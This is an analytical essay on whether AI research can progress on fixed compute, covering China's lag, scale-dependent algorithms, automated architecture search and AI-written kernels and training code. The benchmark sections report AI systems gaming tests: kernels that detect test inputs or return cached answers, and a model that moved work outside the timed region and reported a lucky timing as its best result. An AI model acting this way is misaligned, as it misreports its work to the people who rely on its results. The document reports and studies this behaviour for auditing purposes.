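In leaked remarks to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported the remarks in July 2026. Chief executives have reasons to blame a supplier when they talk to investors, but spending figures also show a large gap in compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI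 combined.

Even so, 80,000 Hours says that Chinese models lag by only about six and a half months, though the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Epoch AI, using the ECI, finds that the lag has stayed about the same, both for Chinese models and for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two groups overlap a good deal.

A short lag between Chinese and American AI companies would not by itself show that researchers can make up for missing chips, because the Chinese companies may know the same algorithms as the American ones. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that the difference in computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind. This is consistent with Chinese companies having a sixteenth of the compute and the same algorithms, while effective training compute at the frontier grows about 13-fold a year. The lag would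 be longer if they had to discover everything themselves. Assuming equal staff, equal weights on labour and compute, and a return to research of 1, their algorithms would be about 2.4 times less efficient if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.58, 4 times if it is 1, and 5.8 times if it is 0.71. The total lag would be about 17, 20 or 21 months, respectively.

All three figures are far above the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours reports. They are also so close together that even a precise measurement of the lag would barely constrain σ. If research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, a company whose trial runs and final training runs are both 16 times smaller can run just as many trials relative to the size of its own models. Its research would not slow down, and the lag would be only the 13 months that come from training smaller models.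 Something other than substitution must explain most of how China has kept up.

One explanation is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to having four times as many chips. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase closes half of a sixteenfold gap in chips, so distillation would cut the expected lag from 13 months to six and a half, exactly the lag that 80,000 Hours reports. Such an exact match is suspect because it leaves no room for any contribution from the Chinese companies' own research.

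Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute distillation saves is less precise. When developers trained smaller models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science, and several orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. Epoch AI thinks that distillation probably reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but less than tenfold. Very small distilled models are much weaker than the original. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on the science test, while a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8 per cent. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, in which case the measured lag is too short.

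Copying ideas can also save compute. Academics came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies released their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. The followers already knew that reasoning models could work, so they avoided spending compute on approaches that fail. But a company that leads the field has nobody to copy, and AI researchers in a software-only feedback loop would have the same problem.

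The gap between the chips American and Chinese developers can use may also be smaller than the gap in production. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, but Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. These should provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Export controls do not prevent Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, so a count of the chips inside China can miss some of those its developers use. In 2025, for example, four Chinese engineers carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia to use about 300 rented servers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has said that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was almost certainly trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand.

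The comparison is still some evidence that research labour can replace compute. DeepSeek invented two widely noticed techniques: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses less compute. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of chips pushes companies to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while richer companies may prefer familiar methods because they lose more when a large run fails.

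But the biggest advances, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which have far more compute. Compute may not be the only reason, since early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Better evidence comes from MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which are poorer and short of chips. They can copy published methods and learn from stronger models, but they still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If thinking could easily replace experiments, they would have a strong reason to run fewer.

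The lag could become more informative if American companies kept their strongest models to themselves. Distillation would then be harder, and if it helps as much as the Institute for Progress estimates, Chinese models should fall several more months behind. But Epoch AI expects leading companies to speed up their own research by running more of the best AI systems, which could also widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stays the same.

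## Whether new algorithms need large-scale computing to be found and to pay off

An algorithmic advance can depend on large-scale computing in two ways. Researchers may need a lot of computation to discover it, or it may bring little benefit until a company uses it in a very large training run. The transformer depends on scale only in the second way. Barnett (2025) points out in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that the transformer's inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight chips. The transformer's advantage over older designs seems to be far greater in today's training runs than it was in 2017.

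If finding new algorithms requires large experiments, a company with a fixed stock of chips can find only a limited number. If new algorithms help mainly at large scale, a company that already has many chips can still use them, but its progress while its hardware was growing would be a poor guide to its progress once that growth stops.

### Undoing past innovations

According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), language models needed about 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012 to perform equally well. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced this gain. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Then they measured how much more computation the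 model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, which determines how strongly each artificial neuron responds, improved efficiency by 17 per cent. A newer way of representing word order improved it by 44 per cent, and changes to the learning-rate schedule improved it by less than 5 per cent. The two largest gains, each nearly doubling efficiency, came from a better optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) and from changes to normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range.

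When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four innovations at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold, well below the 3.43-fold gain predicted by multiplying the innovations' separate effects. They suspect that an old component does worse in a modern model than it did with the parts it was designed for. Estimates that multiply the gains claimed for individual innovations may therefore be much too high.

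The innovations tested explained less than a 10-fold gain in total. Others from the literature explained less than another factor of 10, which leaves the combined gain below 100-fold, out of 22,000-fold overall.

### One innovation at two scales

Gundlach and colleagues trained models of many sizes to compare transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4. Epoch AI puts the transformer's training compute at about 10¹⁵ operations in the first comparison and 3 × 10¹⁶ in the second. The transformer's advantage grew about fourfold just because the models were larger.

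The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates as compute grows. The fitted curves, where L is the loss, C the training compute and 1.9 the lowest loss that any model could reach on this text, are:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9, and five multiply it by about 25. Innovations in transformers since 2017 have barely changed the exponent.

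The other large scale-dependent advance was a better balance between model size and training data. Kaplan scaling, influential advice from 2020, was to put most additional compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that the two methods are about equally efficient at 10²⁰ operations, but that Chinchilla is roughly ten times more efficient at the frontier.

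Extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025, the total gain over LSTMs is 21,400-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 846 and the rebalancing for nearly 10, which leaves about 2.5 for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, these two advances make up 91 per cent of the gain, the share that MIT FutureTech attributes to scale-dependent innovations. For 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues calculate a total gain of 6,930-fold, about a third of the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain.

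These totals are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions are about runs of 10²³. Even the 26-fold gain seems to lie beyond the tested range, since an LSTM would need almost 10¹⁸ operations to reach the corresponding loss. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned transformers.

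Gundlach and colleagues' revised calculation gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. If the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total falls to 485-fold when the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller and rises to 35,860-fold when it is 25 per cent larger. The two large advances provide most of the gain in either case. Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusively shown that past algorithmic progress was biased towards large scales. For the designs in this study, the evidence supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size.

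### Progress without new discoveries

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, so newer models usually use newer algorithms and more compute. This makes it hard to tell from the historical record how much progress came from new algorithms and how much from applying old ones at larger scale.

The apparent rate of progress can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the model to process each word. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers of the same size stays at about twofold, which implies no progress. The advantage over LSTMs can keep growing without any new discovery because the models keep getting larger.

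Forethought recalculated the gains in algorithmic efficiency from 2017 to 2025 with training compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. The total gain fell from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and annual growth fell from about 3.3-fold to about 1.9-fold. But nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, which can happen only once. The rest came from later changes to the transformer, which gave a 1.33-fold gain, and from mixture-of-experts, which gave a twofold gain. Together, these two gains equal about 13 per cent a year over the eight years, close to the 9 per cent that Tadepalli cites for gains that do not depend on larger training runs.

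Even the twofold gain from mixture-of-experts may depend on scale. Forethought cites two later studies. In one, the gain is sevenfold at 10²² operations, and in the other it is 20-fold at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute.

Companies' decisions about compute add another source of error. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains that a company may choose how much compute to use partly based on how good its algorithms are. Suppose a company finds a better training method and therefore pays for a run ten times larger. An outside analyst sees the extra compute and the better model, but not the method, and may credit the improvement to the wrong cause. Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 estimate, accepts that this bias could make the true rate of progress up to nine times slower than he calculated.

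More historical data would help only if it included older algorithms at many scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across different tests, has too few starting models of different sizes to analyse scale dependence. Retraining old designs, as Gundlach and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the amount of compute.

Better data may explain much of the rest. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a new test of model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 alongside datasets from 2019 to 2025. The oldest dataset contained only about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Newer ones draw on the whole internet, with trained filters selecting text that improves a model. The post says a naive reading of the results is that most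 progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. This fits the small gains Gundlach and colleagues found from changes to the transformer after 2017.

However, small experiments could lead researchers to overrate data filtering and underrate a design such as the transformer. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps when compute is limited but helps less as compute grows, until not filtering works best.

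Scale dependence can't explain all recent progress either. Ho observes that in the year before his 2026 essay, capabilities improved even though training compute grew little. He thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Advances that work at any scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab classified well-known innovations by whether they need large amounts of compute to show their main benefit. They drew mostly on published results, then tested several innovations on small versions of GPT-2. The table shows the factor by which they estimate each innovation reduces the compute needed to train a model.

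| Advance | What it changes | Depends on large compute? | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all words in a passage at once | Yes | 20–50× |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the model for each word | Yes | about 7× |
| Sparse attention | Compares each word with only some earlier words | Yes | 4.8–7× |
| Multi-query attention | Reduces the memory that attention needs | Yes | about 1× in training |
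| Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention | Stabilise training, represent word order and speed up attention | No | about 3.5× combined |

The combined 3.5-fold gain comes from an experiment on a model with 165 million parameters, so some useful improvements do not need frontier hardware. Gundlach and colleagues would not count FlashAttention, because it saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. It could still help a company with a fixed stock of chips finish its runs sooner.

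The evidence for the other group, the compute-dependent advances, is weaker. In the experiments, they made the smaller models worse. As the models grew, the advances came to match the older methods but did not outperform them. These results fit the classification but don't show that the advances help at large scale, which the team inferred mainly from the literature.

The classification also describes the scale of computing at which an advance helps, not the scale needed to find it. Sanderson and colleagues say compute-dependent advances may often emerge from small experiments. In an Epoch AI newsletter essay on the team's work, Henry Josephson made the stronger claim that the largest advances are also expensive to develop.

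The transformer's advantage was obvious on a single machine, because in its first translation tests it matched the best earlier systems with between a twentieth and a fiftieth of the computation. Multi-query attention is a better example of an algorithm that needs large-scale computing to pay off. Its inventor tested it in 2019 on models too small for memory to be a serious problem, and its value became clear only as models grew.

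### What past discoveries cost

To study discovery, Barnett listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. He then counted how many of the innovations researchers could still have made under various limits. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips.

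His list supports this figure. In 21 of the 36 cases, the experiments took less than 2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly GPT-2's training compute, but the share of such cases falls sharply over time.

| Date of innovation | Number in Barnett's list | Below 2 × 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Even DeepSeek, which was short of chips, used about 1.6 × 10²³ operations for the work that introduced MLA, its memory-saving form of attention. The transformer paper used nearly 4,000 times fewer. The overall survival rate of one half may therefore be too optimistic for future discoveries.

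Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation in total. Most of them are ways to divide a training run among many chips. Researchers can test such a method in a few steps, without training a whole model, but they may need hundreds of chips at once. One of the nine used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. That work would have been possible under a limit on total operations but not under a limit on the number of chips.

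Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so discovery took more computing than the estimates show. But researchers used the computers they had, and might have managed with less. Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. Under the GPT-2 cap, researchers could still have invented the transformer, but they could not have carried out the Chinchilla study, which took about 10²³ operations.

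When Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments, they assume that useful experiments must grow as fast as the largest training runs. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the largest training runs grew 4.2-fold. This suggests that, at least for published work, the computation needed for useful experiments grows over time, but more slowly than the largest training runs.

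If discoveries take this much compute, a leading company could make many of them without buying more chips. The discovery in the list that used the most compute took about 4 × 10²³ operations. Barnett's figures imply that leading models in 2025 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, enough to repeat that work roughly 25 to 250 times. Compute would become scarce if the amount needed for each discovery kept rising 2.5-fold a year while the stock of chips stayed the same.

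### Designs that AI systems have found

Another question is whether small experiments are enough for automated searches to find new model designs. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that proposes designs, tests them and analyses the results to choose what to try next. It searched among linear attention designs, which replace a transformer's growing record of earlier words with a fixed-size memory. In 1,773 experiments, it found 105 designs that Xu and colleagues call state of the art. The best one's improvement over DeltaNet, an existing design, was nearly three times that of the human-designed Mamba2.

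*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports a similar result for a later system, which also worked on training data and learning algorithms. It puts Mamba2's improvement over DeltaNet at 0.34 points, so a gain nearly three times as large is only about one point. The search also started with a good deal of human help, in the form of about 150 notes drawn from 100 research papers.

These results show that AI systems can find better designs within a family that people have already chosen, but not that those designs would improve a frontier model. A search with so many trials has to use small models. If each of ASI-ARCH's experiments had used 1 per cent of the compute of a frontier training run, the whole search would have used as much compute as nearly 18 such runs. Results at one model size also can't show whether a design's lead grows or shrinks with scale. This is a particular concern for linear attention,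 which has a fixed-size memory like that of LSTMs, because LSTMs fell further behind transformers as compute grew.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that ASI-ARCH reportedly made more discoveries with more compute. Such a system does some of the work of human researchers, but each candidate architecture still has to be trained and tested.

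### Finding the next advances on fixed hardware

AI researchers might get around part of the problem by testing each design at several small sizes and comparing the slopes of the curves. Each full series of runs by Gundlach and colleagues took only about 12 hours on eight older Nvidia chips, and these runs were enough to show the transformer's steeper slope. An AI system could look for steep slopes instead of the best score at one size. Extrapolating far beyond the tested sizes would still be unreliable, but the system could reserve larger trials for the most promising designs.

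Davidson similarly argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress did not slow when near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Josephson replies in Epoch AI's newsletter that an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small for a leading company but uses far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. He thinks experiments of this size are large enough to reveal many scale-dependent advances. If he is right, hardware growth partly explains why progress did not slow, but a company that already has those chips could keep running such experiments.

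Scale dependence suggests slower progress on fixed hardware, but Forethought thinks it could also make a software intelligence explosion more likely. Larger computers may make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile that nobody could have found with past hardware. If an explosion began with many more chips than exist today, AI researchers might find many such algorithms before there were none left to find. This possibility is a reason to be less confident in forecasts based on past progress, but it is not evidence that the undiscovered algorithms exist.

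Small experiments may be especially misleading for reinforcement learning. A model has to succeed some of the time before training can reinforce what it did right, so a model that is too small may learn almost nothing. Forethought considers it likely that reinforcement learning methods depend strongly on scale, but knows of no study that measures how their gain changes with compute. If they work only above a certain size, even a careful series of smaller trials would show no improvement as scale increased.

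## Tests of AI systems that rewrite kernels, compilers and training code

A faster kernel is easier to judge than a new model design because it has to give the same result as the old kernel in less time, which engineers can usually check on a single chip. Slow code should therefore be the bottleneck in the computing stack that AI systems can most easily remove by themselves. Hyperdimensional's case for automated AI research partly assumes that much of the work consists of finding such optimisations in complex software. Tests since 2025 show that AI systems can find them, but the gains in code that experts have already tuned are far smaller than the headline figures suggest.

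### How an automated kernel search works

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, a search system from Google DeepMind, looks for faster kernels. A person supplies a working kernel, instructions and an evaluator, a program that scores new versions. A language model then receives earlier versions from a database and proposes changes to the code. The system compiles each new version, checks its output and times it. The best correct versions go back into the database, and the model builds on them in later rounds. The database also keeps a variety of versions, because an idea that is slow at first may lead to a faster kernel later.

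Many of the gains come from moving less data. A chip has a little fast memory beside its arithmetic units and much more slow memory further away. If one kernel adds two matrices and another sets the negative entries to zero, the first writes its result to slow memory and the second reads it back. Engineers avoid this transfer by combining both operations in one kernel (fusion). They also cut large matrices into blocks that fit in fast memory (tiling). The best block size depends on the matrix, the chip and the compiler, so finding it takes long experience or a lot of trial and error, which a computer can do.

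The search also needs chips, and AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. To limit waste, it starts with small, easy tests and gives harder ones only to candidates that pass.

### What AlphaEvolve saved Google

Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May of that year that AlphaEvolve had sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. AlphaEvolve improved the tiling in a matrix multiplication kernel for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. According to the full paper, *AlphaEvolve*, engineers collected matrix sizes from the kernel's users, gave half to the search and kept the other half to test whether the result worked on new sizes. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with AlphaEvolve's tiling rule than with the one experts had written, and this cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

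These two figures imply that the kernel took about 5 per cent of the training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or 81 per cent, of its old time, so it saves 19 per cent. If that saving equals 1 per cent of the whole run, the kernel's original share of the run was 0.01 / 0.19, or about 5 per cent. By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that took no time would have saved only that 5 per cent.

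If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a saving of 1 per cent equals three to four days of ordinary progress. The saving in labour was larger, because days of automated search replaced several months of engineering according to the paper, or weeks of expert effort according to the announcement. A company can repeat the search for its other kernels and for each new chip. Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, has since announced that the company's cloud customers can also use AlphaEvolve.

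AlphaEvolve also changed how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for choosing a machine, and the formula recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. This figure covers all of Google's computing, not just AI. Google chose the formula over a deep-learning alternative partly because engineers could read and debug it.

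In another test, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-optimised code for FlashAttention, the most common kernel for the attention step in transformers. The code ran on graphics chips that serve a finished model to users. The edits made the kernel 32 per cent faster than the compiler's output. Human experts had to confirm that the final version was correct for every possible input.

AlphaEvolve's hardware result was more modest. It removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU. Tools that Google uses later in the design process found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip may be no better than it would have been without AlphaEvolve.

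All of these results come from Google, and outsiders can't check them. But Google put the tiling rule and the scheduling formula into daily use and confirmed the 0.7 per cent figure with measurements on its production machines, which is better evidence than a benchmark score.

### Kernel benchmarks and their loopholes

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write fast kernels. In each of its 250 problems, the model is given code written with PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and has to write a faster version. The problems cover 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete model designs. An answer counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on five random inputs.

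In February 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the problems at the first attempt. When they could use error messages and timing data to revise their code, the success rate rose from 12 to 43 per cent on single operations and from 36 to 72 per cent on short sequences of operations, but only from 12 to 18 per cent on complete models.

By May 2026, scores under the usual rules were much higher, with kernels by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made two corrections to the test, and GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. With these corrections, none of the seven leading models tested was as fast as PyTorch on average.

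The more important correction was to PyTorch's baseline time, which KernelBench had measured with TF32 off. TF32 is a slightly less precise number format that lets recent Nvidia chips multiply matrices up to eight times faster, and users can switch it on with one line of code. A model could therefore score a large speed-up just by calling Nvidia's standard library with TF32 on.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the test inputs, which had contained only positive numbers. ReLU, a common operation, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it returns all-positive inputs unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checked for the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged, giving an apparent 374-fold speed-up.

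The average of 0.88 understates how useful the models are, because GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half of the problems and a developer can keep PyTorch's kernels for the other half. The model also had only five attempts at each problem and no feedback between them. However, 28 per cent of its correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch, which can make a fast kernel useless for a large model.

False speed-ups have turned up in many other tests. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) gives examples of speed-ups of 50 to 120 times that came from loopholes in KernelBench. *CudaForge* (2025) describes an earlier system's "fake kernels", which often contained no new kernel code and fell back on PyTorch's. An audit in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that KernelBench overestimated the rate of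 correct kernels by 31 per cent. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents sometimes reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times because the kernel saved its first answer and kept returning it. The people in charge added rules against this but didn't read the kernels, so they relied entirely on the rules and the tests.

An automated feedback loop would depend on its tests in the same way. If nobody caught an error, a false gain would count as progress, and an incorrect kernel could damage the next model.

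Engineers can use the amount of arithmetic, the amount of data and the chip's specifications to calculate the shortest possible running time for a kernel. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses this limit to catch cheating, since a kernel that beats it must have skipped some of the work.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), who work for Nvidia, use the same limit to score kernels in *SOL-ExecBench*. They took 235 problems from 124 current AI models and ran them on Nvidia's B200 chip. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a reference version and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit. Their AI agent's median score was 0.732, so it clearly beat the reference versions but fell short of the hardware limit. The checks flagged 14.5 per cent of the agent's submissions for gaming the test.

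Even a correct and much faster kernel may speed up the whole system only slightly. *FastKernels* (2026) tested AI-written kernels inside complete systems that run models for users. Kernel speed-ups of up to 6.6 times became at most 1.25 times for the whole system, and only 20 per cent of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. A speed-up of 1.25 times is still valuable, because a company could do the same work with a fifth fewer chips.

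### Training code with and without room for improvement

Anthropic gives each new model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. The table adds two related tasks from the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's report of the model's test results.

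| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, average speed-up | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 4× in 4–8 hours |
| Kernel, best speed-up on a hard problem | 252× | 190× | 399× | 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 hours |
| New compiler, complex tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% in 40 hours |

A speed-up of 52 times is possible only if the starting code is very inefficient. If the gain came entirely from better use of the hardware, the original code must have used less than 2 per cent of the machine's peak performance (100 / 52 = 1.9). Code that already uses 40 per cent could speed up by at most 2.5 times in this way. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the figure "should not be read as a real-world training speedup" and depends heavily on the starting code. The comparison between models is more informative because they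 all started from the same code. It shows that AI has become much better at this kind of work, but it does not measure how much faster Anthropic trains its own models.

The kernel results also depend on the scaffold around the model. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor with the standard scaffold, but reached a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one.

Mythos Preview also cheated in the training task by moving the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the clock measured only the time to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the scores. In a separate optimisation task, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a faster time by chance. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as its new best, although the typical time was about 7.58. That difference of 1.4 per cent is larger than the saving AlphaEvolve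 made in Gemini's training time. Real gains in well-tuned code can be as small as the measurement noise, and it takes many repeated runs to tell them apart.

A public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun provides better-tuned starting code. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026) reports that contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold speedup. Only four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, always alongside a person. The METR researcher who classified the records found none of the agents' ideas deep, but recent human contributions were often similar.

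One of these agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. The LessWrong post expresses hope that AI will repair faulty training software, and this bug is a small example of such faults.

In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the company Prime Intellect, two AI agents used around 14,000 hours of chip time to improve on the human baseline by 2 per cent. They worked for about two weeks on a version of the contest in which they could change only the optimiser and related settings. They made about 10,000 training runs, and the best result needed 2,930 training steps, compared with 2,990 for the baseline.

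Newer models may do better, but their results also need auditing. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable set a record in a similar contest for image recognition. A later audit found that part of the apparent gain came from gaming the rules.

Success in these contests may not carry over to the largest companies. METR considers it plausible that agents can solve many "textbook" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms at the frontier. But some ideas do carry over. Muon, an optimiser a person invented for the speedrun, was later used to train large Chinese models such as Kimi K2.

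### Rewriting whole programs

AI systems can now rewrite programs far larger than a kernel. In October 2026, the developer Theo Browne published a version of the compiler for TypeScript, a language for web programming, that Claude Opus 5.5 had translated into the language Rust. Claude wrote 1.3 million lines in two weeks for about $24,000. The new compiler passes all 181,711 tests that came with the translation and runs 1.61 times as fast as the original on real projects. An earlier attempt with OpenAI's Codex cost more than $420,000 and reached about 84 per cent compatibility. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, moved from Zig to Rust in July 2026.

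Browne says he never read the new code. He could take that risk because the old compiler defined the correct behaviour and came with a huge set of tests. Writing a compiler is still difficult for AI without an existing program to copy. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview passed 77.2 per cent of the complex tests, short of the 90 per cent that Anthropic treats as equivalent to 40 hours of human work.

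Like a TypeScript compiler, which plays no part in training a model, the compilers that translate model code for AI chips are large programs with existing versions to copy. Errors in them may be harder to notice than mistakes in web code, which usually make a test fail. A small numerical error in a training run might only make the finished model slightly worse.

AI-written code also increases the load on tools that programmers share. GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, received about one billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, according to Anthropic. A small team at Anthropic has since built an in-house replacement, Scion, in five months. A company can therefore remove some software bottlenecks in months. But GitHub's problem was partly a hardware one, since it has also had to add capacity to keep up.

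Faster debugging also helps. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little information about the problem. Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days.

### Moving code off Nvidia's chips

CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and kernels written in it don't run on other makers' chips without translation. Even moving a kernel from one generation of Nvidia chips to the next can be slow. Ouyang and colleagues note that engineers took two years after the release of Nvidia's Hopper chips to adapt FlashAttention to them. If AI could do this work in days, companies could switch more easily to whatever chips they can get.

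Google already trains Gemini on TPUs, using its own kernel language instead of CUDA, and AlphaEvolve achieved its 23 per cent gain on that system. There is much less evidence for other chips. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls the scarcity of data a major bottleneck. CUDA makes up only 0.073 per cent of one popular collection of public code, and there is probably even less code for most of its rivals. One test the survey lists for chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, includes only 30 expert-verified kernels.

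*KernelGenBench* (2026) tests models and agents on chips from several makers. One of its checks against cheating is to inspect what the hardware actually ran, but this works only on Nvidia's chips, so fake kernels are easier to miss on the others.

In an example from the Mythos Preview system card, a user asked the model for a tutorial on transferring optimisations from graphics chips to a different kind of AI chip. The user caught four factual errors, and a "triple-check" then found four more, including a function that did not exist.

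None of these tests moved a complete training system from one maker's chips to another's, so they don't show how long that would take. This kind of move should suit AI fairly well, because the old kernels define the correct output, as the old TypeScript compiler did for Browne. AI might therefore greatly reduce Nvidia's software advantage within a few years.

### How much faster the same chips can run

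If a training run uses 40 per cent of its chips' peak computation, perfect code could make it at most 2.5 times faster (100 / 40). That is a large gain, equal to about nine months of growth in the world's stock of AI chips at the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year. But a company could make this gain only once, so it would speed up growth only temporarily.

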